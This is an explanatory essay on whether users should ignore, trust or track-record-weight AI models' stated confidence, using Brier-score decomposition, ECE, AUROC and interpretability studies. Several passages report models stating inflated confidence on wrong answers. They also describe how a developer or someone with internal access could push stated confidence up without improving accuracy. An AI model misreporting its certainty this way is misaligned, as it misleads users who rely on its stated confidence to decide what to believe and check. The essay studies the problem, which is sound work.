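# Should users ignore an AI model's stated confidence or weight it by its track record?

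## What stated confidence is and how it is scored

Stated confidence is how certain an AI model says it is of its own answer, either as a probability or in words. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, will state their confidence whenever a user asks. Most of the tools for scoring it come from meteorology, where forecasters have been giving probabilities for far longer.

In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) ask a model to find the third decimal digit of √867, multiply it by √456 and round to a whole number. Suppose the model replies, "85, and I am 95% sure." That answer is right. But √867 is about 29.44486, and a model that rounded this to 29.445 too early would use 5 instead of 4 and answer "107", quite possibly with the same 95% confidence. A user who doesn't do the calculation sees only one of these replies and has to decide how much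 to believe it.

Suppose a model says it is 95% sure of an answer. A user who ignores stated confidence gives this answer the same credence as all the model's other answers. If the model gets 80% of such questions right, that credence is 0.8, which is the model's accuracy (*a*), the share of its answers that are right. Under face-value trust, the user adopts 0.95 as their own probability. Under track-record weighting, the user looks up how often the model's past answers at "95%" were right and uses that share as their probability.

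A user can doubt a model's stated confidence and still believe its answer. The user who ignores the 95% still gives the answer 85 a probability of 0.8, and may well act on it. Correcting the stated confidence can even raise belief in the answer. ffrench-Constant and colleagues asked some questions whose answers only someone who had been there would know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. On these, the stronger models tended to state 25%, the figure for a blind guess among four options, but they picked the right option far more often than that, so a user who corrects the 25% should trust the answer more.

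### Four things called confidence

The word covers at least four different quantities, and studies that compare them keep finding that they come apart.

Assertive tone is the most visible sign of confidence. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) includes instructions for a second model to rate a sentence from 0 to 100 on tone and hedging alone, regardless of whether the sentence is true. An answer of just "85" earns a rating near 100 because it contains no hedge, and so does a firm refusal to answer for lack of information. A terse model therefore rates as highly confident on this scale without having stated how confident it is.

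Stated confidence is a number, or a phrase with a probability attached. ffrench-Constant and colleagues ask for a number from 0 to 100 along with the answer. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) offers the model ten phrases, from "No chance" (0 to 0.1) to "Almost certain" (0.9 to 1). The form of the request matters. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, put the same questions to five small open models in three ways: a number out of 100, a choice of five labels, and a choice between answering and passing, where a right answer earned one point, a wrong one lost two and a pass earned nothing. The numbers and the labels barely correlated (0.13 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement in ranking). In 13,121 of 15,000 replies the model stated 90 or more, yet it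 passed in about a quarter of those cases when given the option. Answering was worthwhile whenever the chance of being right exceeded two thirds, so a model acting on a stated confidence of 90 would never have passed. These were small models of an older generation, and larger ones may be more consistent, but the result is a reason not to treat "the model's confidence" as a single number that stays the same however it is measured.

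Confidence can also be calculated from the probabilities a language model assigns to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) as it writes. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in an answer gives the probability of the whole answer, but researchers usually take the geometric mean so that long answers don't look doubtful just because they are long. This measures how likely a certain wording is in a certain place. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, held the answers of five open models fixed and changed only the text in front of them. The average token probability was 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had produced the answer. Most chatbot users never see these probabilities. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) point out in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that users see only the generated text,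 so they rely on stated confidence and on cues such as hedging.

A patient user could measure agreement between repeated answers by hand. Ghosh and colleagues drew ten answers to each question, with some randomness, and grouped them by meaning. If nine of the ten are 85, agreement is high. This takes ten queries instead of one, and a model that makes the same rounding error every time will show high agreement on a wrong answer, such as 107.

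The scoring below works for any of the four once someone has turned it into a number between 0 and 1. Stated confidence is the one that users see and are told to disregard.

### Scores that reward honesty

In 1950 Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau wanted a way of grading rain forecasts that gave forecasters no reason to write down anything except what they believed. The grading schemes of the day, he complained, tempted them into "hedging" or "playing the system". The score Brier (1950) proposed in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* is the mean squared gap between probability and outcome. For a model's answers, with *p* the stated confidence and *y* equal to 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong,

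Brier score = average of (*p* − *y*)²

Lower is better. An answer at 95% costs 0.0025 if it is right and 0.9025 if it is wrong. (Brier added up the gaps for rain and for no rain, so his own figures run from 0 to 2 and are twice today's.)

The virtue of the score lies in what it does to someone who shades the truth. Let *q* be the real chance that an answer is right, and *p* the number reported. The expected score is

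*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*²
= *p*² − 2*pq* + *q*
= (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)

The reporter can't change the second term. The first is zero when *p* = *q* and positive otherwise, so the honest report gives the best (lowest) expected score, and misreporting adds a penalty equal to the square of the difference between *p* and *q*. If the real chance is 0.7, the expected score is 0.21 for reporting 0.7 and 0.2725 for reporting 0.95. A rule that gives the honest report the best expected score is called a proper scoring rule.

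Many scoring rules that look sensible don't make honesty the best strategy. One such rule uses the distance between the stated confidence *p* and the outcome *y* as the penalty, without squaring it. If the real chance is 0.7, reporting 0.7 has an expected penalty of 0.42, while claiming certainty has an expected penalty of only 0.30, so a forecaster graded this way learns to say 100%. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, single out this linear score as improper despite its intuitive appeal.

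The main alternative to the Brier score is the logarithmic score, which is also proper. Its penalty is −ln *p* for a right answer and −ln(1 − *p*) for a wrong one, or about 0.05 and 3.0 at 95% confidence. A wrong answer at 100% gets a penalty of 1 under the Brier score but an infinite penalty under the logarithmic score, which no number of later right answers can offset. Because a model's stated confidence is sometimes 100% for a wrong answer, the Brier score is more practical for this purpose. Gneiting and Raftery describe a result by which a proper score adds up the losses of decision-makers who face different stakes, such as one who acts only at 90% confidence and another who already acts at 30%. The Brier score gives all such thresholds equal weight, while the logarithmic score gives more weight to those near 0 and 1.

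A proper score such as the Brier score is useful here even though chatbots aren't rewarded by it during a conversation, because users are forecasters too. Ignoring a chatbot's stated confidence, taking it at face value and weighting it by its track record each give the user a probability that the answer is right. A proper score can compare all three methods on the same answers.

### Calibration and resolution

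Two hypothetical models each get 60% of their answers right. One, the flat model, states 60% confidence every time. The other, the sorting model, states 100% on half its answers, of which 90% are right, and 10% on the other half, of which 30% are right. The sorting model's confidence is too high on the first half and too low on the second, but most of its mistakes are in the second half.

Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the share of answers that are right at that confidence level. The flat model is perfectly calibrated, but the sorting model is not. Resolution is how much the share of right answers differs between confidence levels, and the flat model has none. Calibration on its own is a poor sign of knowledge, because a forecaster can achieve it without knowing anything about the weather. In *Calibeating*, Foster and Hart (2022) cite a 1998 theorem that a forecaster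 can guarantee calibration in the long run whatever the weather does.

The Brier score takes in both properties, and a standard piece of algebra separates them. Sort the answers by stated level. Let level *k* hold a share *w* of all answers, with stated confidence *p* and a share *o* of right answers. Then

calibration error = sum over levels of *w*(*p* − *o*)²
resolution = sum over levels of *w*(*o* − *a*)²
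**Brier score = calibration error + *a*(1 − *a*) − resolution**

By the same algebra as above, the average score within one level is (*p* − *o*)² + *o*(1 − *o*). Averaging the first term over the levels gives the calibration error. Averaging the second gives *a*(1 − *a*) minus the resolution, which is the variance of the *o* values around *a*.

For the flat model the sum is 0 + 0.24 − 0 = 0.24. For the sorting model it is 0.025 + 0.24 − 0.09 = 0.175, so the sorting model has the better score despite its worse calibration.

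The middle term is the score of a user who ignores confidence. Someone who knows only that the model is right 60% of the time, and gives every answer a probability of 0.6, scores 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 whatever confidence the model states. No other constant probability scores better, as Brier noted. It rained three times in his table of ten forecasts, and he worked out that a forecaster who couldn't tell one day from another should say 30% every time, which scores 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 in today's units. The actual forecasts scored 0.095. A user who ignores confidence and also misjudges the model's accuracy adds the square of that error to the score.

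In *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, Siegert compares three forecasts: the forecast as issued, the same forecast with each stated level replaced by the frequency observed at that level, and a constant forecast at the overall frequency. These correspond to taking stated confidence at face value, weighting it by its track record, and ignoring it. Calibration error is how much worse the user scores by taking confidence at face value than by using the track record. Resolution is how much worse the user scores by ignoring confidence than by using the track record. Taking confidence at face value therefore beats ignoring it only when resolution exceeds calibration error. Using the track record can never score worse than either on the answers used to compile it, but whether that holds for new answers has to be tested.

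Taking stated confidence at face value can be much worse than ignoring it. For example, an overconfident model might sort its answers into the same two piles as the sorting model but state 100% confidence on the good pile and 90% on the bad one. Its resolution is still 0.09, but its calibration error rises to 0.185 and its Brier score to 0.335, worse than if the user had ignored these numbers. With the model's track record, the same user would read "100%" as 0.9 and "90%" as 0.3 and score 0.15.

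Comparing raw Brier scores can be misleading because the benchmark *a*(1 − *a*) changes with accuracy. ffrench-Constant and colleagues compare models with 0.1875, the score of someone who guesses blindly among four options and states 25% confidence each time. But the most accurate model in their test was right 82.7% of the time, and at that accuracy, ignoring stated confidence already gives a score of 0.143. At 98% accuracy, ignoring it gives a score under 0.02, and even a perfect confidence signal could lower the score by no more than that.

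It also depends on what else the user knows. Siegert warns that the overall frequency is often too weak a fallback. When he compared forecasts of European summer temperatures with a forecast based on the previous year instead of the long-run average, nearly half their apparent resolution disappeared. Something similar can happen with models. Suppose the sorting model's good pile was all arithmetic and its bad pile all obscure trivia. A user who ignores confidence but knows the accuracy in each subject gives the arithmetic answers a probability of 0.9 and the trivia answers 0.3, and scores 0.15. The fair benchmark for that user is *a*(1 − *a*) calculated separately for each subject.

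The formula is exact only if all the answers in a level carry the same stated number. When researchers group 91%, 95% and 99% into one bin, the parts no longer add up exactly. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) reports mismatches of 0.003 to 0.006 for stated confidence, which are small but not always negligible compared with the terms themselves.

### Expected calibration error and AUROC

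Papers on language models more often report two other figures, expected calibration error (ECE) and AUROC. To compute ECE, researchers sort answers into bins by confidence, then average the absolute gaps between each bin's average confidence and its accuracy, weighting each bin by its number of answers. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. An AUROC of 0.5 means that confidence separates right answers from wrong ones no better than chance.

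| Model (accuracy 60%) | ECE (lower is better) | AUROC (higher is better) | Brier at face value | Brier with a record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat: always 60% | 0 | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Sorting: 100% or 10% | 0.15 | 0.81 | 0.175 | 0.15 |
| Overconfident: 100% or 90% | 0.35 | 0.81 | 0.335 | 0.15 |

ECE ranks the flat model first, though its confidence doesn't help a user distinguish right answers from wrong ones. *The ACUTE Protocol* (Subramani, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) gives a more extreme example. On a task with 50% accuracy, an estimator that assigns 0.75 to every right answer and 0.25 to every wrong one separates them perfectly but has an ECE of 0.25. An estimator that assigns 0.5 to every answer has an ECE of zero, even though it doesn't separate them at all.

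This also happens with real models. Ghosh and colleagues compared stated confidence, after recalibration, with agreement between repeated answers on 842 questions, of which the models got 28% right. Stated confidence had about half the ECE (0.033 against 0.068), largely because it stayed close to the overall accuracy. Agreement had twice the resolution and a better Brier score (0.147 against 0.171). ECE also depends on the choice of bins. In the same comparison, the ECE of a third signal, a classifier trained on the models' internal activity, fell from 0.050 to 0.034 when the researchers used ten bins instead of fifteen.

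AUROC has the opposite limitation because it uses only the order of the confidence figures. The sorting model and the overconfident model both score 0.81, although users benefit from believing the sorting model and are harmed by believing the other. AUROC also ignores accuracy, so users may have very little to gain from the confidence figures even when AUROC is high.

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider AUROC less useful for deployment than calibration, since it does not measure whether stated confidence matches accuracy. That seems right for a user with no record of the model's past results, who can only take the number at face value. For a user with a record, AUROC matters more. Zhu and Ebert, two meteorologists, explain in their notes on forecast verification that statistical correction can always repair calibration, in principle, but cannot add resolution. A table of past results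 can correct an overconfident 90% to 30%, but it cannot separate right answers from wrong ones if the model gave them all the same number.

Users will have trouble finding any of these figures for the model they use. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed the technical reports and model cards of nine model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. The documents for all nine gave results on dozens of benchmarks, but none reported calibration.

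## The case for ignoring AI confidence

Leo Notenboom, who answers the public's computer questions, writes in Ask Leo's *Why I Cringe When I Hear People Are Using ChatGPT*, "Ignore the confidence and be skeptical of the answer." He uses chatbots every day and thinks they are right most of the time. But he worries that their wrong answers sound just as authoritative as their right ones, and that a reader who doesn't already know the subject can't tell which answers are wrong.

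Similar advice is now common. Gradient Institute's *The Everyday Guide to Using AI Safely* (2026) tells readers not to trust an answer just because it sounds confident, and not to ask a chatbot to check its own facts, because it can repeat its errors. The blogger Brian Teeman calls confidence "a performance" and accuracy "evidence."

All three mainly concern tone. tianpan.co's *Your Model's Confidence Score Is a Vibe, Not a Probability* (2026), an article for software teams, extends the distrust to the stated number. In its opening example, a team lets an automated support agent issue a refund only if the underlying model states at least 90% confidence. The model states 95%, and the agent issues the refund based on a policy clause that the model made up.

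The mathematician Terence Tao agrees that AI models' stated confidence is unreliable, but not that users should ignore it. In a February 2026 interview with the Atlantic, quoted at length by the blog Conversable Economist, he complained that AI tools "do not rate their own confidence accurately" and often claim complete certainty. But he also called confidence "very important information" when it comes from people, and asked for "more honest AIs". He would have no reason to want AI confidence improved if he thought users should ignore it. Trent Cash takes a similar view in Carnegie Mellon University's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*. Google's Gemini had predicted about ten right answers out of twenty in a drawing game and got fewer than one, yet Cash still suggests asking chatbots how confident they are when the question is important.

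### Four reasons to ignore it

The most basic reason to ignore the confidence figure a language model gives is that it is only more generated text, "a fluent-sounding token like any other", as tianpan.co puts it. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (Vandeventer, Imrem and Wild, 2026) says that when you ask a model how confident it is, "the answer is more text", and argues that training on text teaches a model to sound sure in the way people do, but not how often people who sound that sure turn out to be right. Nothing in such training would tie "95%" to nineteen right answers out of twenty.

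Vandeventer and colleagues have an interest in the matter because their company, Duo Dimensio, develops a rival kind of model that learns from numerical records instead of language. They also concede that someone can calibrate a language model's confidence from outside, using answers whose outcomes are known. Weighting confidence by track record does this, so their argument counts more against taking stated confidence at face value than against weighting it.

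Confidence also persuades people whether or not it is justified. Dan Klein, a computer scientist at Berkeley, calls chatbots "plausibility engines" in Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever*. He says their makers optimise for things like speed and user satisfaction, which are not the same as truth. Notenboom speculates that people find it hard to think critically about anything that seems so eager to please, because they instinctively avoid giving offence. Experiments would have to show whether confidence sways readers more than it should, but if it does, a user who means to give it a little weight may end up giving it a lot. Courts exclude some relevant evidence because they expect jurors to make too much of it. By the same reasoning, a user might do better not to look at a confidence figure even if it were informative. This argument is more convincing about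 tone than about stated confidence, though, because a user can check "95%" against a table of past results but has no such table for an authoritative tone.

Users also have trouble noticing that the numbers are wrong. One mistake at 95% proves nothing, because a perfectly calibrated model makes such a mistake one time in twenty. Even a short run of answers often won't reveal the problem. Suppose a model's answers at "95%" are right only 80% of the time. A user who checks ten of them has a 38% chance of finding no more than one mistake, which is about what a calibrated model would produce. Most users won't check even ten. They can't judge answers outside their own field, which is where they need the most help, and if they check only the answers that look odd, they get a skewed picture of the rest. Developers rarely publish calibration results, so users usually can't look them up either.

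The last argument for ignoring confidence is that the rule is simple and hard to exploit. It requires no arithmetic and applies as well to a new model as to an old one. tianpan.co describes stated confidence as the easiest to manipulate of the things people call confidence. A company that wanted more trust in its chatbot could train it to claim 99% confidence more often. Users who take the number at face value would then believe more of what they read, but those who ignore it would not be affected.

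A track record protects users only while it is up to date. For example, a model might state 95% confidence on half its answers, of which 90% are right, and 60% on the other half, of which 50% are right. A user who relies on this record gets a Brier score of 0.17 (lower is better), while a user who ignores the stated confidence gets 0.21. If an update then makes the model state 95% every time without changing its answers, the user with the old record gives every answer a probability of 0.9 and scores 0.25. The user who ignores confidence still scores 0.21, so the outdated record worsens the score by 0.04, as much as the current record improved it.

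### Where the number comes from

The "generated text" argument is partly a claim about what happens inside a model, and researchers can test that claim on models whose internals they can inspect.

Xia, Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs*, searched the training data for the source of a model's stated confidence. For each test question, they retrieved ten training documents that shared words with the question and answer, and ten that shared words with the request for confidence and the number the model gave. They then estimated which documents had more influence on the stated confidence, based on how similarly each document and the model's reply would change the model in training. In OLMo2-13B, an open model, the documents about the subject had more influence in only 78 comparisons for every 100 in which the documents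 about confidence did. The model seems to be copying the way people talk about being sure.

But the smaller OLMo2-7B showed the reverse, with 142 wins for the subject documents to every 100 for the others. The ratios hardly changed (to 0.75 and 1.41) when the researchers left the stated number out of the calculation. Xia and colleagues take this as a sign that the method is robust. It also suggests the method can't explain the difference that matters to a user, which is why a model states 95% on one question and 60% on another.

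*Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (Miao and Ungar, March 2026) provides stronger support. Miao and Ungar studied three families of open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. As a model processes text, its internal activity at each step is a long list of numbers, which researchers treat as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Some directions in this space correspond to recognisable properties. Miao and Ungar found one direction that tracked how often a model got a question right over 50 attempts, with a correlation of 0.80 in one of the models, and another that tracked the model's stated confidence. The two directions were almost perpendicular, with a cosine similarity below 0.04, where 0 means perpendicular and 1 means the directions coincide.

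Miao and Ungar also calculated the confidence direction by subtracting the model's average activity on low-confidence cases from its average activity on high-confidence ones, and calculated the accuracy direction in the same way. When the model only had to rate its chances, the similarity between the two directions reached +0.26. When it had to give a rating and solve the problem in the same reply, the similarity fell as low as −0.63, meaning the directions were partly opposed. By adding or subtracting activity along the confidence direction, the researchers also moved Mistral-7B's average confidence on the same set of maths problems from 23% to 99%.

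Two directions can be at right angles while the quantities they measure rise and fall together, so this finding doesn't settle the matter in favour of ignoring confidence. On a chart of people's heights and weights, the axes are perpendicular, yet taller people tend to be heavier. A model's activity could likewise shift along both directions at once whenever a question is easy. Miao and Ungar do show that anyone with access to a model's internals can change its stated confidence without changing its accuracy, which strengthens the argument about exploitation. Finding out whether confidence and accuracy move together in ordinary use requires scoring the model's answers. Miao and Ungar call the problem a readout failure, meaning that the models contain information about their own limits but don't report it accurately. When the researchers used the accuracy signal to adjust the stated number,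 Mistral-7B's expected calibration error fell from 35.1 to 3.3 percentage points.

Miao and Ungar's models rated their chances before solving a problem, or without solving it at all. A chatbot that replies "85, and I am 95% sure" has already written its answer when it states its confidence. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) studied this second situation in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, mainly using Google's Gemma 3 27B. They investigated whether the model works out its confidence only when someone asks, or forms an assessment as it finishes the answer and retrieves it later.

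Several experiments suggested that Gemma retrieves a confidence estimate stored at the line break right after its answer, before it reaches the request for a rating. The researchers took the internal activity at that line break from a question on which Gemma had stated low confidence and inserted it at the same point in a high-confidence question. The stated confidence fell, although the question and answer hadn't changed. In another experiment, with a short prompt, they blocked the model from looking back at the question and answer as it produced the number. This changed the output about 10% of the time, no more than a control did. Blocking access to the line break changed it up to 21% of the time.

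Activity at the line break explained 38% of the variation in Gemma's stated confidence, while token probabilities explained 10%, so the stored assessment measured more than how predictable the wording was. But Gemma's stated confidence was no better than the average token probability at distinguishing correct answers from incorrect ones (AUROC 0.71 versus 0.75).

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, also from March 2026, examines whether internal confidence affects what a model does. The researchers gave models factual questions with four possible answers and the option to abstain. In Gemma 3 27B, they then raised or lowered an internal confidence signal, which they had derived by comparing questions where the model leaned strongly towards an answer with questions where it leaned only weakly. Gemma abstained on 28.2% of the questions without this intervention,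 on 66.5% with the signal at the lowest setting tested, and on 7.0% with the signal raised.

That signal is different from the stated number, for which the evidence is only correlational. In all four models tested, confidence stated beforehand helped predict which questions a model would later decline, even after controlling for token probabilities and question difficulty. This makes it hard to argue that the number is unconnected to anything else in the model. But the connection can be loose, as in the small models that Ghosh and colleagues tested. A signal that guides behaviour can also be wrong. As Gemma's internal confidence rose, it answered more questions, but its accuracy on the ones it answered fell from 59.2% to 53.7%.

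The model's stated confidence is still generated text, but so is its answer. The mathematics magazine Plus gives the example of a model that names Malabo as the capital of Equatorial Guinea because "Malabo" is extremely likely to follow the words "the capital of Equatorial Guinea is". The likely word is also the correct one, because people who write about the country mostly get its capital right. Stop Citing AI's *But ChatGPT Said…*, a page that Notenboom cites, describes a chatbot's answer as "a common combination of words, not a fact". That fairly describes how the answer was produced, but it doesn't show how often such answers are right. Likewise, stated confidence predicts correctness if answers given with higher confidence are right more often, whatever process produced the number.

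A model with no internal assessment of its answers could pass this test by imitating its sources. For example, it might get 90% of questions right on topics that people write about firmly and 60% right on topics where they hedge, with half its questions of each kind. It might copy their style by stating 99% confidence on four fifths of the questions on firm topics and two fifths of those on hedged topics. Its answers at 99% would then be right 80% of the time and its other answers 67.5% of the time.

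The difference is real, but using it improves the Brier score only from 0.1875 to about 0.184. A user who ignored stated confidence but knew which topics were which would score 0.165, and adding stated confidence to that knowledge would not improve the score. The "generated text" argument therefore gives a reason to suspect that some of the information in stated confidence is about the topic, which an experienced user may already have, but it doesn't show that stated confidence carries no information.

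### One credence and a lot of checking

A user who ignores stated confidence gives every answer the same credence and checks the ones that matter. If that credence is 80%, the user checks every answer when a decision requires 90% certainty and none when it requires 70%. Notenboom recommends double-checking anything even mildly important. Gradient Institute suggests asking whether accuracy matters and whether the output is easy to check. This sorts answers by what is at stake, but gives the user no way to choose which of several equally important answers to check first.

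Checking takes time, and Axios points out that it can use up the hours the tool saved. The quicker substitutes are poor. Notenboom suggests asking two or more AIs the same question and comparing their answers. Tanise Pagnan Ceron, a research fellow at Bocconi University, objects to estimating accuracy that way. She argues that developers train their models on much the same web pages, so if one model is wrong, another probably is too. Asking the same model again has a similar weakness. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, drew three more answers to each of 99 trivia questions. All three repeated the original mistake in four of DeepSeek Flash's nine errors and two of Claude Sonnet 5's eight. Agreement is weak evidence that an answer is right unless the second source is unlikely to share the first one's mistakes, though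 disagreement is still a useful warning.

Users lose nothing by ignoring a model's confidence when they can easily check its answer thoroughly. Tao worries about AI arguments that look polished but contain a weak step that is hard to spot. According to OpenAI, he recommends formal verification with tools such as Lean, which checks a proof line by line. Once a proof has passed, a mathematician doesn't need to know how sure the model was.

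Most questions have no such checker, so the user has to rely on the single credence, and neither the rule nor the advice to "be skeptical" gives a number for it. Someone who treats a model that is right 95% of the time as a coin flip gets a Brier score of 0.25, when a credence of 95% would have given 0.0475. Trusting a poor model too much also worsens the score. The user can find out how accurate a model is only from its past answers.

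People who argue for ignoring confidence also rely on past answers. Notenboom's remark that AI is right most of the time is an estimate of accuracy based on experience. He also distinguishes between subjects, saying that a good answer about Windows File Explorer may justify a little more trust in the next answer about File Explorer, but not in an answer about health. Gradient Institute tells beginners to "build a feel" for where AI is reliable. *A Black Box Procedure for LLM Confidence*, a LessWrong forum post, makes the strongest claim on this side, that stated confidence doesn't correlate with accuracy. Its alternative begins with asking the model a simple, verifiable question on the topic with web search switched off, and distrusting it on that topic if it fails. This is a seed question, one whose answer the assessor already knows, and it provides a track record of one answer.

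Ignoring stated confidence requires a smaller record of checked answers than weighting it does, which may be the best thing about the rule's simplicity. A hundred checked answers are enough to estimate an accuracy of 80% to within about 8 percentage points. If the user splits the same hundred equally among five confidence levels, the margin at each level is closer to 18 points, and estimates that imprecise can easily serve the user worse than the overall average. But a user who takes Notenboom's advice seriously will be checking answers all the time, and could build the larger record by taking a few more seconds per check to write down the model's stated confidence.

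## The case for weighting confidence by track record

Suppose a user has kept such notes on 100 answers from one model. The model stated 95% confidence on 80 of them, and 68 of those (85%) were right. It stated 60% on the other 20, and 8 of those (40%) were right. Its overall accuracy was 76%.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions, getting 68 of 80 right when it states 95% confidence and 8 of 20 right when it states 60%. These forecasts can be compared by Brier score, the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong), where lower is better. A user who takes the stated confidence at face value scores 0.166. A user who ignores it and gives every answer 76%, the model's overall accuracy, scores 0.182. A user who adjusts for the track record, reading "95%" as 85% and "60%" as 40%, scores 0.150. The model is overconfident at both levels, but taking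 its confidence at face value is still better than ignoring it.

If the model gave the same answers but stated 99% instead of 95%, and 90% instead of 60%, the face-value score would worsen to 0.216, and the user would do better to ignore the numbers. The user with a record would read "99%" as 85% and "90%" as 40%, and would still score 0.150. For this user, stated confidence only sorts answers into groups, so the labels "red" and "blue" would work just as well if they produced the same groups.

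### Confidence as evidence

If a model tends to state higher confidence when it is right than when it is wrong, its stated confidence is evidence about whether an answer is right. Bayes's rule can be used to calculate how much that evidence should change the probability that the answer is right. The rule is simplest when written in odds, the chance that an answer is right divided by the chance that it is wrong. An accuracy of 76% means odds of 76 to 24, or about 3.2.

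new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how often the evidence turns up when the answer is right, divided by how often it turns up when the answer is wrong. In the example, the model gave high confidence to 68 of its 76 right answers (89%) and 12 of its 24 wrong ones (50%), so the likelihood ratio of high confidence is about 1.8. It gave low confidence to 11% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones, a ratio of about 0.21.

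A user who starts by giving the model a 76% chance of being right moves to 85% when the model states high confidence and to 40% when it states low confidence, which matches the model's record. But a user who recognizes a well-known trick question might start at only 50%. High confidence should then raise that to 64%, and low confidence should lower it to 17%.

Calculated this way, "95%" is rather weak evidence, since it less than doubles the odds that an answer is correct. It would need a likelihood ratio of 6 to justify moving from 76% to 95%, and 19 to justify moving from 50% to 95%. Low confidence is more informative because it cuts the odds by nearly a factor of five. A user of this model should pay most attention when it states low confidence, although the 60% it gives in those cases is still too high.

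Multiplying the odds can go wrong if the user's doubts and the model's confidence have the same source. If the user starts at 50% and the model states 60%, both because the topic is obscure, the calculation counts the obscurity twice.

A different problem arises when the user moves to a harder subject, where the model gets, say, only 50% of answers right. If the likelihood ratios carry over, "95%" now means 64%. If the track record carries over, it still means 85%. The user can get a hint about which holds by counting how often the model states high confidence. For the record to hold at 50% accuracy, the model would have to do so less often than before, on only about 22% of its answers. If the likelihood ratios hold, it will do so on about 70%. So if the model states high confidence as often as ever in a subject where it often fails, those answers are probably right less than 85% of the time.

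### Good's theorem

In a 1967 note, the statistician I. J. Good proved that, under certain conditions, a rational person should never expect to lose by looking at free evidence before making a decision. Under those conditions, a user should never expect to be better off not knowing how confident the model is. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) traces the idea back to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 article by Hosiasson.

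The 100 answers illustrate the proof. Suppose a user gains 1 point for acting on a right answer, loses 4 for acting on a wrong one, and gets 0 for not acting. Acting is worthwhile if the chance of being right is above 80%. A user who ignores confidence has to treat all 100 answers alike. Acting on all of them would gain 76 points and lose 96, so this user acts on none and ends with 0. A user who considers confidence can treat the 80 high-confidence answers differently from the other 20. Acting on only the 80 gains 68 points and loses 48, for a net gain of 20.

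The user who looks can always choose the same policy for both groups, and then does exactly as well as the one who ignores confidence. Choosing separately can therefore only help. In general,

sum over signals of P(signal) × (expected value of the best action given that signal) ≥ expected value of the best single action

Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, compare this to taxation. A government that picks the best tax regime for each state will do at least as well in total as one that picks the best single regime for the whole country.

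Users do equally well with or without the model's stated confidence if the same action is best whatever the model states. In the example, checking the stated confidence changes what a user does only if the minimum probability they need before acting on an answer is between 40% and 85%. Users with a lower minimum should act on every answer, and those with a higher one should act on none.

| Loss per wrong answer (chance needed to act) | Ignoring confidence | Face value, "95%" and "60%" | Face value, "99%" and "90%" | With the record |
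|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points (67%) | 28 | 44 | 28 | 44 |
| 4 points (80%) | 0 | 20 | −20 | 20 |
| 10 points (91%) | 0 | −52 | −52 | 0 |

Weighting a model's stated confidence by its track record never does worse than ignoring that confidence, as Good's theorem predicts. Taking the confidence at face value sometimes does much worse, because the user isn't updating on it correctly.

The theorem applies even when the source is unreliable. Ahmed and Salow give the example of a tipster who forecasts whether a horse will win. The listener needs only an opinion about how likely a win is if the tipster predicts one, and how likely it is if the tipster doesn't. If the two chances are the same, the listener will disregard the tip and lose nothing. With a chatbot, the two chances come from its track record. The theorem concerns what the user should expect before looking, given the user's own probabilities.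 Those probabilities can be wrong, and looking can still turn out badly on a particular occasion because the tip may mislead.

### What the theorem demands

Good's theorem applies only if the evidence takes no money or effort to obtain. Reading a number already on the screen takes almost none, but building the record that gives the number its meaning takes work, and the theorem doesn't show whether that work is worthwhile. Looking at the evidence also mustn't change the facts that matter to the decision. If asking for a confidence figure led the model to give a different answer, the user would be comparing two sets of answers, and Good's inequality wouldn't apply.

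For the result to hold, the user must also have definite probabilities and act to maximise expected value. *Can free evidence be bad?* shows that it doesn't carry over to people whose probabilities are imprecise, at least under the plausible existing theories of how such people should decide. Many users of a new model are in this position, and might be able to say only that "95%" means somewhere between 60% and 90%. Ye, in *The Value of Evidence in Decision-Making*, points out that the principle implies people should prefer free evidence to none, but not that they should prefer more informative evidence to less. For example, it supports looking at the model's confidence without settling whether an exact percentage is better than "high" or "low". Ye defends a replacement principle that covers such comparisons.

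Another condition is that people can tell what evidence they have received. Ahmed and Salow imagine an unmarked clock whose single hand points in one of 60 directions, which an observer can judge only to within one position either way. If the hand is at 53, the observer learns that it is at 52, 53 or 54. Two of those are even, so a glance makes "even" look likelier although the true position is odd, and it misleads in the same way at every other position. Someone who can pay 60 cents for a bet on odd or even that returns a dollar will buy the losing bet every time, and would have done better not to look. Whether people's evidence really works like this is disputed, but a printed "95%" largely avoids the problem because a user can read it exactly. A reply's tone is harder to read, which is another reason to keep records of stated confidence instead. *The value of cost-free uncertain evidence*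 (2021) proves a version of the theorem for people who represent uncertain evidence as likelihood ratios.

The most important condition for chatbots is that people update correctly. Good's proof assumes that people will move to the probabilities their earlier views imply, which philosophers call conditionalizing. Neth shows in *Rational Aversion to Information* that people must also be certain in advance that they will do this. Someone who sees even a small risk of overreacting may be right to refuse free information.

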